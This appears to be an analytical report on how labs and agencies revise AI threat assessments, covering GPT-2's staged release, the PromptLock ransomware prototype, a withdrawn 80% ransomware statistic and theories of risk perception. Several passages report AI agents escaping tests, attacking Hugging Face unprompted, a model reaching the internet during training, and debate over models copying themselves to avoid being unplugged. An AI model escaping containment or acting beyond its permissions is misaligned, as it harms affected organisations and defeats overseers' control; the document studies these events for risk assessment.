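In these six cases, tests prompted the reassessment when the system was new, and an incident or demonstration did so when it was already in use. Timing may therefore explain part of the apparent difference between biology and image generation. Labs do most of their testing around a release, before the public has had a chance to misuse the model. Once a model is on sale, a lab may not test it for the same danger again until something goes wrong.

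It also matters which harms each institution covers. OpenAI's framework covers only harm on a very large scale, so fake nude photographs probably wouldn't raise a rating under it, however many there were. Ofcom's duties cover the photographs but not whether a model could help somebody make a virus. If every lab had to retest its released models twice a year, for common harms as well as catastrophic ones, it would be easier to tell whether incidents come before reassessment in some fields because of the harm itself or because nobody was testing for it.

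## Are assessments lowered when a threat proves smaller than reported?

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publicly lowered a biology rating after the laboratory trial in which AI gave novices no significant advantage. This might suggest that assessments are easier to raise than to lower.

Three other alarms were later corrected. OpenAI released a language model it had withheld for fear of misuse, university researchers turned out to have written some supposedly criminal malware, and MIT's business school withdrew a paper about AI in ransomware attacks. These cases show how quickly a correction can come and how far it spreads, but they are well known because somebody corrected them, so they can't show how many false alarms go uncorrected.

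### GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that writes coherent paragraphs. It released only the smallest of four versions because it feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others in emails or automate abuse on social media. Many academics who worked on language models disagreed. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Howard (2019) lists two of their complaints: that the model was nothing special, and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to get media attention.

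OpenAI released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. By then, OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) describes how OpenAI looked for evidence that GPT-2 was being misused. OpenAI divided possible attackers into people with few skills, programmers who could build something like a spam tool, and well-resourced groups such as state hackers. It then monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. Some users discussed misusing GPT-2, but they showed little understanding of the technology, and the discussions had declined by mid-May. OpenAI believed that media coverage of its announcement had prompted them.

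OpenAI accepted that it could not rule out misuse by state hackers and organised criminals, who seldom plan their operations on public forums. It also could not see what people did with downloaded copies of its model. By 2025, many people used its models through its own services, and OpenAI (2025) could write that AI companies had a "unique vantage point" on misuse.

After monitoring GPT-2 for misuse, OpenAI judged the threat from less skilled attackers to be less immediate than it had thought, but made no such claim about states. Finding no misuse is weaker evidence about states if their misuse is harder to detect. Suppose OpenAI had thought there was a 50% chance that amateurs were misusing GPT-2, and the same chance that states were. If its monitoring would have caught the amateurs 70% of the time and the states 5% of the time, finding nothing should have lowered the first probability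 to about 23%, but the second only to about 49%.

The monitoring could reveal even less about the full model, which nobody could download until November. To assess that model, OpenAI relied partly on a Cornell University survey in which people rated the credibility of GPT-2's writing out of 10. The full model scored 6.91, the next largest 6.72 and the medium version 6.07. The full model's small lead over the next largest made OpenAI more inclined to release it.

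Other findings gave more reason for caution. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained versions of GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the text written by the full GPT-2 model, but OpenAI considered that rate too low to rely on the detector alone.

Withholding the full model had also become less useful. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and by November other developers had released larger models. OpenAI also wanted to finish its staged release as a test case for others. Releasing the full model therefore doesn't show that OpenAI had come to consider GPT-2 harmless.

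### PromptLock

In late August 2025, the security company ESET (2025) announced that it had discovered "the first known AI-powered ransomware", which it named PromptLock. The program sends fixed instructions to a freely available OpenAI model, which writes small scripts that search a computer's files, copy some of them and encrypt them. ESET had found samples on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for analysis. It had not seen PromptLock in any real attack, and thought the program was either a proof of concept or unfinished.

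Md Raz, a doctoral candidate at New York University (NYU), and his colleagues built the program to demonstrate that a language model could carry out a complete ransomware attack. According to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*, ESET learned this two days after its announcement. ESET dated its update 3 September, about a week after the announcement.

PromptLock was therefore a researcher's demonstration, not a misuse incident. That affects the assessment of intent, because no criminal had written the program, but it affects the assessment of capability much less, because the prototype worked. Anyone who had raised their estimate of criminals' interest in AI because of PromptLock should have lowered it again, but perhaps only slightly, because a real criminal had used Claude to develop and distribute several kinds of ransomware, a case Infosecurity Magazine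 covered alongside PromptLock.

ESET saw the news as support for its belief that PromptLock was a proof of concept, and kept its claim to have found the first AI-powered ransomware. The headline of its press release was unchanged in July 2026. The claim is defensible if "ransomware" means a type of program, but many readers would take "the first AI-powered ransomware" to mean that criminals had started using it.

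The specialist press reported the correction quickly, but it didn't always reach the people who had read the original story. Tom's Hardware's *The first AI-powered ransomware has been discovered* had the subtitle "Hackers finally discover a practical use for local AI models". The website published the correction as a separate story, so readers of the first could easily miss the second. Infosecurity Magazine added the correction to its original article, which is better for people who find the article later.

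The NYU researchers did some of the correcting themselves by contacting journalists, according to iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware*. By 2 September the correction had reached the incident monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, whose entry describes a prototype that had caused no harm (*NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype*, 2025). ThaiCERT, Thailand's official computer emergency team, had also passed on the first report. Its notice, *PromptLock*, included ESET's caveat that the program was a proof of concept.

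### The 80% figure

*Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, April 2025) attributed 2,272 of the 2,811 ransomware attacks it examined from 2023 and 2024, or 80.83%, to "AI-enabled" groups. Two of the paper's four authors were affiliated with MIT's business school, MIT Sloan, and the other two worked for Safe Security, which sells an AI-driven tool for measuring cyber risk.

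The paper lists eight AI-enabled groups, whose attacks add up to exactly 2,272, so the researchers counted every attack by these groups, whether or not AI played any part in it. In the main text, they attribute the attacks to groups that use AI, but in the executive summary they make the stronger claim that "AI drives 80% of the ransomware attacks".

The evidence that the groups used AI was thin as well. For four of the eight groups, which account for 1,707 attacks, the paper's table cites only CISA advisories. Gooding (2025), writing for the security company Socket, points out that these advisories do not mention AI. For a fifth group, Akira, with 314 attacks, the table cites an article whose title describes the group as "poised" to use AI in 2025, which is after the period the paper covers.

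Without these five groups, the share falls from 81% to 9%. The real share could be higher, because attackers can use AI without leaving a trace.

The figure spread for about six months before prominent critics attacked it. In September 2025, Sivesind wrote in *When Ransomware Meets AI* that the statistic "isn't theoretical". In late October, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont called the paper that reported the figure "absolutely ridiculous". He objected that some of the groups it described were operating before the generative AI boom. The paper also gives WannaCry as an example of an AI-powered attack, although that 2017 outbreak spread by exploiting a flaw in Microsoft's software.

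MIT Sloan soon withdrew the paper and gave its article about the research a more neutral title, Techzine reported. The editor's note on that article, Church's *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*, explains only that MIT Sloan had removed references to a working paper "that is being updated following recent reviews". The note does not identify the claim that had caused the problem.

TechRadar had repeated the original claim in *Only 20% of ransomware is not powered by AI* and later covered the withdrawal in *Well, that is awkward*. Some companies kept using the figure. Expedient's *The AI Paradox* (2025), a company post dated 6 November, a week after Gooding described the criticism, still cited "a staggering 80%" and credited MIT Sloan.

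There is no clear sign that the figure entered official assessments. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Ransomware Threat Outlook 2025-2027* used information available up to 4 September 2025, so it could have included both the 80% figure and PromptLock, but its passage on AI mentions neither. The passage lists ways attackers use AI, such as developing malware and automating negotiations with victims, and forecasts that "some cybercriminals" will almost certainly adopt it.

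Britain's NCSC also seems not to have believed the figure. Its November 2026 forecast of an AI-powered ransomware attack on critical infrastructure would have made little sense if AI had already driven most ransomware attacks in 2023 and 2024.

### Can established controls manage AI hacking?

By September 2026, AI agents from several labs had broken out of tests and attacked real organisations, and some people feared much worse. Such fears are harder to check than a piece of malware or a table of attacks. *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) reports the views of security specialists who thought these fears had gone too far. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne took the break-ins seriously, but complained that people were using cyber security as "an excuse for these AI doomer arguments".

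Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic over safety concerns, claimed that nobody could unplug a leading model once it was in use, because it would copy itself to thousands of other computers. Matt Tait, who used to work for GCHQ, replied that such models need extremely expensive machines found almost only in data centres. Matt Hartman, a former CISA official, argued that companies could monitor their agents, restrict their permissions and look for unusual behaviour, though this would sacrifice some speed and capability.

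Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that within six to 12 months a swarm of agents could create a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) capable of "taking over the entire internet". Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC, called this "not a credible warning" because Amodei had not explained how the agents would break in, how the botnet would survive or how it would escape law enforcement.

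Three days after the article, a model that OpenAI was training reached the internet. The incident fits Hartman's view fairly well, because one established control (the network settings) failed but another (monitoring) quickly caught the problem.

ARTEX, the free hacking tool in the FBI's November warning, is a more serious problem for the specialists' arguments. Hartman's controls are for companies that run their own agents, but attackers ran ARTEX themselves and had no reason to restrict or monitor it. Tait's point about expensive machines does not help either, because the attackers could use cheap models and did not need to steal or copy a leading one.

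Fixing known flaws is an established control, and the victims could have fixed the ones that ARTEX typically exploited. The specialists may therefore be right that organisations could manage much of the danger, even if many will not.

The AI Security Institute's Zero Energy test is harder to answer in this way, because GPT-6 Astra took over a hardened network. But nobody was watching it, so one of Hartman's main controls was missing. Neither ARTEX nor the test comes close to showing that agents could take over the internet. A careful assessor could therefore lower the estimate for that scenario but not for more ordinary attacks.

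### Who pays for a false alarm?

Agencies have a reason to warn too often, because other organisations carry out the checks. Suppose a warning would make hospitals spend 200,000 hours of staff time on extra checks, which would prevent an attack that would make them lose a million hours. The warning is worthwhile for the hospitals if the chance of such an attack is above 20%. If the agency counts the hours lost to an attack in full but the hours spent on checks at only a tenth, it will issue the warning whenever the chance is above 2%.

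The same reasoning makes a warning hard to withdraw. People would blame an agency if an attack came a week after it withdrew a warning, but few would notice if the warning stayed in force a year too long.

The events of 2025 and 2026 give this some support. In Congress, Seth Magaziner asked why Anthropic had taken two weeks to detect a Chinese spying campaign, and California sued OpenAI after its agents attacked Hugging Face. The 80% paper drew ridicule, a milder consequence than a lawsuit. However, researchers wrote it, and these cases are weak evidence of how much blame an intelligence agency would face for either mistake.

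A high rating can delay an AI lab's product, so a lab has more reason than a government agency to correct a false alarm about its own model, but also more reason to dismiss a real threat.

False alarms can waste defenders' time and misdirect their efforts. Beaumont argued that real ransomware cases pointed to stolen passwords and missing multi-factor authentication (a second check when somebody logs in), and that organisations should focus on these. Gooding warned that inflated statistics affect how companies set priorities and spend money. She cites a survey, sponsored by the security company CrowdStrike, in which 38% of security chiefs ranked AI-enabled ransomware as their top concern, although the survey contained no evidence of such attacks.

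The harm a false alarm does also depends on the advice that comes with it. Companies that followed British ministers' advice after the Mythos announcement would have benefited even if the ministers had overestimated the model, because the same precautions protect against ordinary attacks. A company that responded to the 80% figure by buying an expensive product to stop AI ransomware might have gained very little.

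### What a downward revision should contain

People find it easier to say that a threat has fallen when they can credit somebody for it. In *Online Scams, Crypto Fraud, and Digital Extortion*, Stifel (2026) told Congress that the national security threat from ransomware had decreased over five years, "thanks in part to the work of this committee". She heads the Ransomware Task Force, which began its work at the start of that period. She may be right, but it is easier to say this than to admit that the original estimate was too high.

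A useful downward revision should restate the old judgement, explain what new evidence changed it, and list the measures people can now stop taking. The three corrections differ in how much of this they include.

| Correction | Old judgement | New evidence | What changed in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on GPT-2 | Larger versions could enable misuse | Monitoring, partners' research and copies by other groups | OpenAI released the full model |
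| ESET on PromptLock | The first known AI-powered ransomware | The NYU researchers had contacted ESET | ESET added an update but kept its main claim |
| MIT Sloan on the working paper | Not repeated in the editor's note | "Recent reviews", without details | MIT Sloan withdrew the paper and edited its article |

OpenAI's account is the most complete. In August 2019 the company also explained what might make it change its plan to release the full model, such as malicious use of the version it had just released. Outsiders could then check its November decision against those reasons.

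When a threat proves smaller than reported, agencies and labs most easily forget to revisit the measures they took in response. When the US government lifted its export controls on Claude Fable 5, for example, a stricter filter stayed in place, so defenders still faced some of the restrictions that the alarm had prompted.

Suppose a university team uses the fictional model Heron to break into a test network, and in June an agency rates Heron's threat to hospitals as high. In September, two other teams fail to repeat the result with the same tools, and the first team finds that it had accidentally left a password where Heron could read it. The agency should publish the new, lower rating next to the June one and explain the password mistake. It should also tell hospitals that they can stop the daily checks it asked for in June, but should keep installing security fixes, which they already needed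 before the Heron incident.

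## What drives the revisions?

In the Heron example, the reason for the lower rating is clear, because a mistake in a test had produced the higher one. In real cases several explanations usually compete, and more than one can be true. They make different predictions, though:

- **Better models.** Ratings should rise when a more capable model comes out, whether or not anybody has misused it. Ratings of older models should stay where they were.
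- **New evidence from tests.** A revision should concern the ability that the test measured, and reassuring results should lower a rating.
- **New evidence from incidents.** A revision should be larger if the incident would have surprised someone who knew the earlier evaluations. It should also affect the right part of the assessment, so a failed safeguard should change the view of safeguards.
- **Attention to vivid events.** A revision should grow with the amount of coverage, even if the incident is of a familiar kind, and fade as the coverage does.
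- **Institutional and commercial interest.** Assessors with the same evidence should reach different conclusions, depending on what they want to fund, sell or avoid blame for.
- **Politics.** Revisions should follow changes of government, diplomatic quarrels and personal distrust.

### Why vivid events carry so much weight

The best-known account of vivid events is *Availability*, by the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1973). They asked 152 people whether each of five consonants, including K, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people chose first place for most of them, because it is easier to think of words that begin with a letter such as K than words that have it third.

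People judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, which Tversky and Kahneman call the availability heuristic. This often works because common events are usually easier to remember, but it fails when something else makes an event memorable. For example, a driver who has just seen an overturned car may think for a while that accidents are more likely.

People often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, as when they guess whether a letter appears more often first or third in English words. An agency with files and statistics should be less prone to this. But Tversky and Kahneman knew of no reason to think political analysts' intuitive predictions were any safer, and offering people money for accuracy in the letter task made no difference.

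Availability, the habit of judging risk by how easily examples come to mind, can also make people worry too little. Tversky and Kahneman cite a study of flood plains in which managers treated the floods they had recently experienced as the worst they needed to prepare for. An official who has seen AI used only against old, unpatched flaws may find it hard to imagine an attack on a well-defended network. Availability could then lead officials to worry too little before the first such attack and too much after it.

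### How alarm spreads

An assessment is usually the work of several people. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, describe how concern grows or shrinks as news of an event passes between scientists, agencies, journalists, campaigners and friends, who each select some of the information and add an interpretation. Concern tends to grow with the volume of coverage, public disputes between experts, and dramatic or symbolic language. It can also shrink, as it did for smoking and radon gas in homes.

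The idea of "signal value" explains why a small incident can cause great alarm. A train crash that kills many people may change little because everybody understands trains, but a minor accident at a nuclear reactor suggests that the operators do not understand their system and that worse may follow. This reaction can be reasonable. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the damage to one company mattered less than the discovery that OpenAI could not contain its agents.

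Public concern can influence official assessments before they are published, so they are not a neutral baseline for measuring such reactions. When the US Environmental Protection Agency was assessing the pesticide EDB in 1984, the public was worried about chemicals in food and groundwater. That concern influenced the assessment, which concentrated on those two routes even though the agency knew that emissions from leaded petrol also exposed many people.

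Kasperson and colleagues deny that there is a "true" risk that society then distorts. If they are right, nobody can show that a reaction is excessive just by comparing it with experts' estimate of the risk. Their view seems too strong for the narrower question of what a model can do, because two teams can give the same model the same task and compare results. It is more persuasive about which harms to count. They also call their work a framework, not yet a theory that predicts which events will cause alarm, so almost any reaction to an AI incident would fit it.

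*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) describes availability cascades, which usually follow a striking event and in which a belief becomes more plausible because more people express it. Some people adopt the belief because they lack information and assume that others know more. Others privately doubt it but repeat it to avoid disapproval. Both groups make the belief look better supported to the next person.

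An agency that cannot test a model has good reason to take another agency's warning seriously. But if it repeats that warning, a third agency may wrongly count the two as separate pieces of evidence. The claim that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks spread in a somewhat similar way, as companies and news sites repeated MIT Sloan's figure without checking the table it came from.

Kuran and Sunstein also describe "availability entrepreneurs", who try to start a cascade to help their cause. They may work in government, business, the media or a charity, and their motives may be selfish, generous or both. Anthropic fit the description when it used the GTG-1002 campaign to argue for limits on chip exports, which doesn't make its argument wrong. Availability entrepreneurs can do good by drawing attention to a long-neglected problem.

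### Events that open a window

Political scientists study why governments act on a problem at one time and not another. John Kingdon argued that problems, proposed solutions and political conditions develop separately, and that a "policy window" opens when they come together. A crisis often triggers this. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* describes such focusing events as sudden, rare and harmful, and adds that their effects vary over time and across policy areas.

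Thomas Birkland has done much of the research on focusing events. His book *After Disaster* compared the political effects of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998) found that most focusing events change which issues dominate the agenda in their field. Interest groups then often try to widen the issue or contain it.

The policy window explanation fits the Grok scandal well. Britain had announced its ban on nudification tools before the scandal, so the proposal already existed when the public became angry. Officials did not have to change their view of what image models can do. A policy window can therefore lead to a new law without any revision of the threat assessment, and researchers who treat every new rule as a sign of greater concern will mistake policy windows for revised assessments.

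Whether the launch of Claude Mythos Preview counts as a focusing event depends on the definition. Nobody had reported any harm from it. Birkland (2018) thinks Kingdon's original definition was too broad and that later research has mostly kept to sudden events that dominate the agenda. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study of public reactions to ChatGPT, argues for extending the definition to product launches, prototypes and chief executives' presentations. The wider definition suits AI better, since governments reacted to Mythos within days, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because some launch or speech precedes almost every decision.

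### Slow revision

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Robert Jervis argued that leaders and their advisers fit new information into what they already believe, and so notice change late. He thought some of this was sensible, since a single report is often wrong. But he also found that people draw overly broad lessons from dramatic events they lived through.

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock asked political experts to state in advance how much an outcome should change their minds. When events contradicted their predictions, they usually changed their minds less than they had said they should. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2014), David Mandel and Alan Barnes checked more than 1,500 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts and found them accurate but too cautious. The analysts would have done better with probabilities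 closer to 0% or 100%.

An agency that is slow to revise its assessment can seem to over-react when it finally does. It may ignore four sound test results because none seems decisive, then change its view sharply after an incident. Someone who sees only that last change would attribute it to the press coverage. If the agency had adjusted its rating a little after each test, it might have reached the same rating by the same month without seeming to panic.

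### The cases side by side

| Case | Trigger | Did the model change? | Was the evidence new? | Direction | Time to response | Other pressures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Monitoring and research | No | Yes | Down | 9 months | Copies by other groups |
| NCSC on software flaws, May 2025 | Not stated | Models had improved | Unknown | Up | 16 months between assessments | None known |
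| Anthropic on GTG-1002, November 2025 | Misuse incident | No | Mostly on intent and safeguards | Up, but no new formal level reported | 2 months | Sales, export policy |
| Grok, January 2026 | Widespread misuse | Mostly no | On safeguards and demand | Up | About 2 weeks | Public anger, regulators |
| Biology trial, February 2026 | Laboratory trial | No | Yes, and fairly reassuring | None known at the labs | None | Newer models, fear of blame |
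| British ministers on Mythos, April 2026 | Announcement and test | New model | Yes | Up | 8 days | Wish to make companies act |
| US controls on Fable 5, June 2026 | Researchers' demonstration | No | Very little on capability | Up | 1 day after the Treasury heard | Distrust of Anthropic |
| End of those controls, June 2026 | New filter and promises | No | Some, on safeguards | Down | 18 days | Anthropic's plan to go public |
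| OpenAI after Hugging Face, July 2026 | Unprompted acts by agents | No | Yes, on containment | Up, but not for capability | Same month | Public attention |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Tests | New model | Yes | Up | 25 days after the first warning | The July attack |
| FBI on ARTEX, November 2026 | Misuse incidents | Attackers used several models | On access and scale | Up | About 3 months | Tension with China |

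In six rows, the assessment or response changed even though the model stayed the same or mostly the same, so better models cannot explain those changes. The Fable 5 controls are the clearest example, because the government tightened and then relaxed its judgement within three weeks. Better models do help explain the reactions to Mythos and Astra, where tests measured abilities that earlier models lacked.

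The labs' responses mostly match what the incidents revealed. Anthropic improved detection after GTG-1002, and OpenAI improved containment after the Hugging Face incident. If vivid events simply made the labs more concerned about everything, they would probably have raised their capability ratings too, but neither is known to have done so for a released model. This suggests that they were responding to evidence rather than attention. However, a higher rating can delay or restrict a product, so commercial interest could also explain why they didn't raise ratings.

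No lab is known to have responded to the biology trial, which suggests that the labs don't simply follow the evidence. They had good reasons for caution, but an equally uncertain result in the other direction would probably have changed something.

The Fable 5 order was the fastest response and rested on some of the weakest new evidence, as one would expect if attention or politics drove it. Media attention is a poor explanation, though, because officials heard privately from Amazon's chief executive and most of the coverage came after the order. There may have been a small cascade inside the government, in which officials who had not tested the bypass relied on the alarm of people they assumed had tested it. Existing distrust of Anthropic explains the same facts, and the public record is too thin to distinguish the two explanations.

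Institutional and commercial interest is the hardest explanation to test. A lab can have a commercial reason for either a high or a low rating, so neither rating alone is evidence for it. The explanation can be tested only if someone records beforehand which rating would serve a given lab's interests.

No single explanation covers every case in the table. The table can't show how often an incident leads to a revision, because it omits the many misuse reports, such as OpenAI's in February 2026, that led to no known reassessment.

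### Models kept improving

When an agency raises its capability rating after an incident, the higher rating may be correct but reflect newer models rather than the incident. AISI estimates that the length of cyber tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, so an agency that takes five months to respond is assessing models that can handle tasks about twice as long as models could at the time of the incident.

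Incidents and model releases are so frequent that a revision is also likely to follow one by coincidence. If publicised incidents and major releases each happened once a month on average, at random and independently, 63% of dates would have an incident in the previous 30 days, 63% would have a release, and 40% would have both. The fact that a revision came within a month after an incident is therefore weak evidence that the incident caused it. News reports often say a revision came "after a string of incidents", but that description would fit almost any month of 2026.

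Statements about "AI" in general, which include most of those by intelligence agencies, cover a changing set of models. An assessment made in November 2026 covers models that did not exist in May. This problem is much smaller when an assessor re-rates one named model, as OpenAI did with GPT-2.

### A study that could separate the explanations

A sound study would need the first published version of each assessment and the last day on which its writers could add information. The US threat assessment of March 2026, for example, used nothing later than 14 March, so an incident after that day cannot have influenced the text, even if it happened before publication.

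People who do not know the dates would then score the texts. An editor would remove the names of incidents, models and officials, so that coders could not guess which passages came after a scandal. They would score capability, access, intent, exposure and safeguards separately. Two coders should work independently, and the researchers should check their agreement with a measure such as Cohen's kappa:

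kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Abraham and colleagues compared two sets of phases for self-driving cars, one based on media reports and the other on official records. The two sets agreed little more than would be expected by chance, with a kappa of 0.062 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). If coders agreed this little, the rest of the study would be unreliable.

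Most importantly, the researchers would compare only judgements about the same version of a model before and after an incident. For general statements, they could use a second model as a comparison. If assessors' average score for Heron rises from 4 to 6 after an incident, while their score for a similar model without an incident rises from 4 to 5, roughly one point of Heron's rise needs an explanation specific to Heron. This comparison may understate the incident's effect, because assessors can also learn something about rival models from it.

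The study also needs comparison dates with no notable incident. The researchers should choose these dates, and decide which incidents count as notable, before they read the assessments. Otherwise they could find an earlier incident to match any revision.

Attention to an incident needs to be measured separately. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues used the number of Google searches for the term. A study of assessments could also count newspaper articles and questions in parliament, though all these measures would miss a private phone call to a minister. More serious incidents also attract more coverage, so independent experts should rate each incident's importance without seeing how much coverage it got. Researchers could also compare a break-in that a lab disclosed on the day of a general election, when few people would read about it, with a similar one disclosed in a quiet week. The comparison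 would show how much the coverage mattered.

An agency's revisions can also be tested without measuring attention. For a fixed model, a well-run agency's revisions should average zero over many cases, because its rating should already include any rise it could predict. In the earlier example with the old flaw, the agency moves from 20% to 27% after an incident and to about 6% without one. Weighted by the chance of each, the two results average exactly 20%. If an agency revises its ratings of fixed models upwards nine times out of ten, and those rises are as large as its largest cuts, it is probably reacting to something other than evidence.

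Sample size may be the greatest obstacle to finding out whether incidents drive revisions. If agencies raise a rating in 20% of ordinary months and 40% of months after an incident, researchers need about 80 months of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The NCSC published three of its main assessments in almost three years, so a study would have to combine many agencies and labs. Many of them copy from one another, so their revisions would not all be independent.

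No published study of AI threat assessments appears to combine these features. Abraham and colleagues come fairly close in method because they correct for delay, use and attention, but they studied incident counts, not what officials concluded from them.

### What the incident counts can't settle

Incidents are recorded so often that it is hard to tell whether ratings simply follow their number. The OECD's monitor, which collects media reports, has the largest count. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) gives the monitor's totals for incidents and hazards as about 2,700 in 2024, about 4,600 in 2025 and more than 4,600 in the first eight months of 2026. The monthly average rose from about 225 to 380 and then to at least 575. The 2026 figure is about 19 a day, so every revision that year came within hours of a recorded incident or hazard.

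The monitor's figures depend heavily on when they were retrieved. *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, 2025) uses the monitor's data up to October 2024 and reports more than 500 incidents and hazards a month by late 2023, with a peak of 844 in early 2024. That peak alone is almost a third of the 2,700 in the newer figures for all of 2024. The monitor has probably changed how it collects or groups reports. Comparing the old peak with the 2026 average would suggest that incidents had fallen by about a third, while the newer series shows them more than doubling.

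The World Internet Conference warns that changes in collection methods can affect the totals. Databases also define incidents differently. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), the AI Incident Database covers events in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, while AIAAIC also includes events that could cause harm. A researcher's demonstration might therefore appear in AIAAIC but not in the AI Incident Database.

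Adjusting incident data can change the date of an apparent shift, and therefore whether a government's reassessment seems to have come before or after it. Deepfake incidents in the AI Incident Database surged in 2023, but when Abraham and colleagues adjusted for media attention and the spread of deepfake software, the shift appeared in March 2022. A government that raised its assessment in late 2022 would appear to have acted before the shift in the raw data, but months after it in the adjusted data.

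Assessments may also influence how many problems people later report. Cebrian and colleagues simulated a regulator that receives more reports than it can handle from the public, organised volunteers and experts. When it dealt with the highest-priority reports first, it reduced severe risks more effectively but tended to neglect problems that ordinary users reported. The researchers warn that this neglect could discourage users from reporting and distort the regulator's picture of the risks. Because the simulation assumes that the regulator's attention affects reporting, it shows how a distortion could arise but not how large it is in practice.

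An incomplete count of incidents can disprove a claim that a type of incident never happens. In *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), people who work on government policy said that even a lower bound on how common incidents are would help them assess risk.

### Strong action on weak evidence

A government that acts dramatically after a minor incident may have judged the incident correctly. For example, an agency might see a 3% chance of Heron enabling an attack on the power grid that would cost £10 billion, which is an expected loss of £300 million. Protection that would certainly prevent the attack costs £350 million, so it is not worth buying. If a weak piece of evidence then raises the probability to 4%, the expected loss rises to £400 million and the protection becomes worth buying.

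The agency has gone from doing nothing to spending £350 million because its estimate rose by one percentage point. Outsiders who see only the spending may think it panicked. Small changes in an estimate lead to large responses more often when the possible harm is large and irreversible, since waiting for strong evidence could mean waiting for the attack itself. The argument for acting on weaker evidence is stronger still when the measure is temporary. If a test could settle the matter in two weeks, a two-week restriction may do little damage compared with the harm it might prevent, which is the best defence of the Fable 5 controls.

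Sunstein (2005), in *Precautions against What*, points out that nobody can take precautions against everything, because each precaution creates other hazards. Because of the availability heuristic, people often guard against the hazard that comes to mind most easily. According to Kasperson and colleagues, operators around the world shut down and restarted nuclear plants more often for safety checks after the Three Mile Island reactor accident in 1979, although shutting down and restarting are by far the riskiest stages of operation.

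The Fable 5 controls did similar harm, because defenders lost the model along with everyone else. In the power grid example, if the restrictions also delay repairs and so add £60 million in expected losses from ordinary attacks, their full cost is £410 million. At that cost, the agency should not impose them at 4%. An alarmed official is most likely to leave out the cost of delayed repairs, because a break-in that a technician prevented with Heron is much harder to picture than a blackout.
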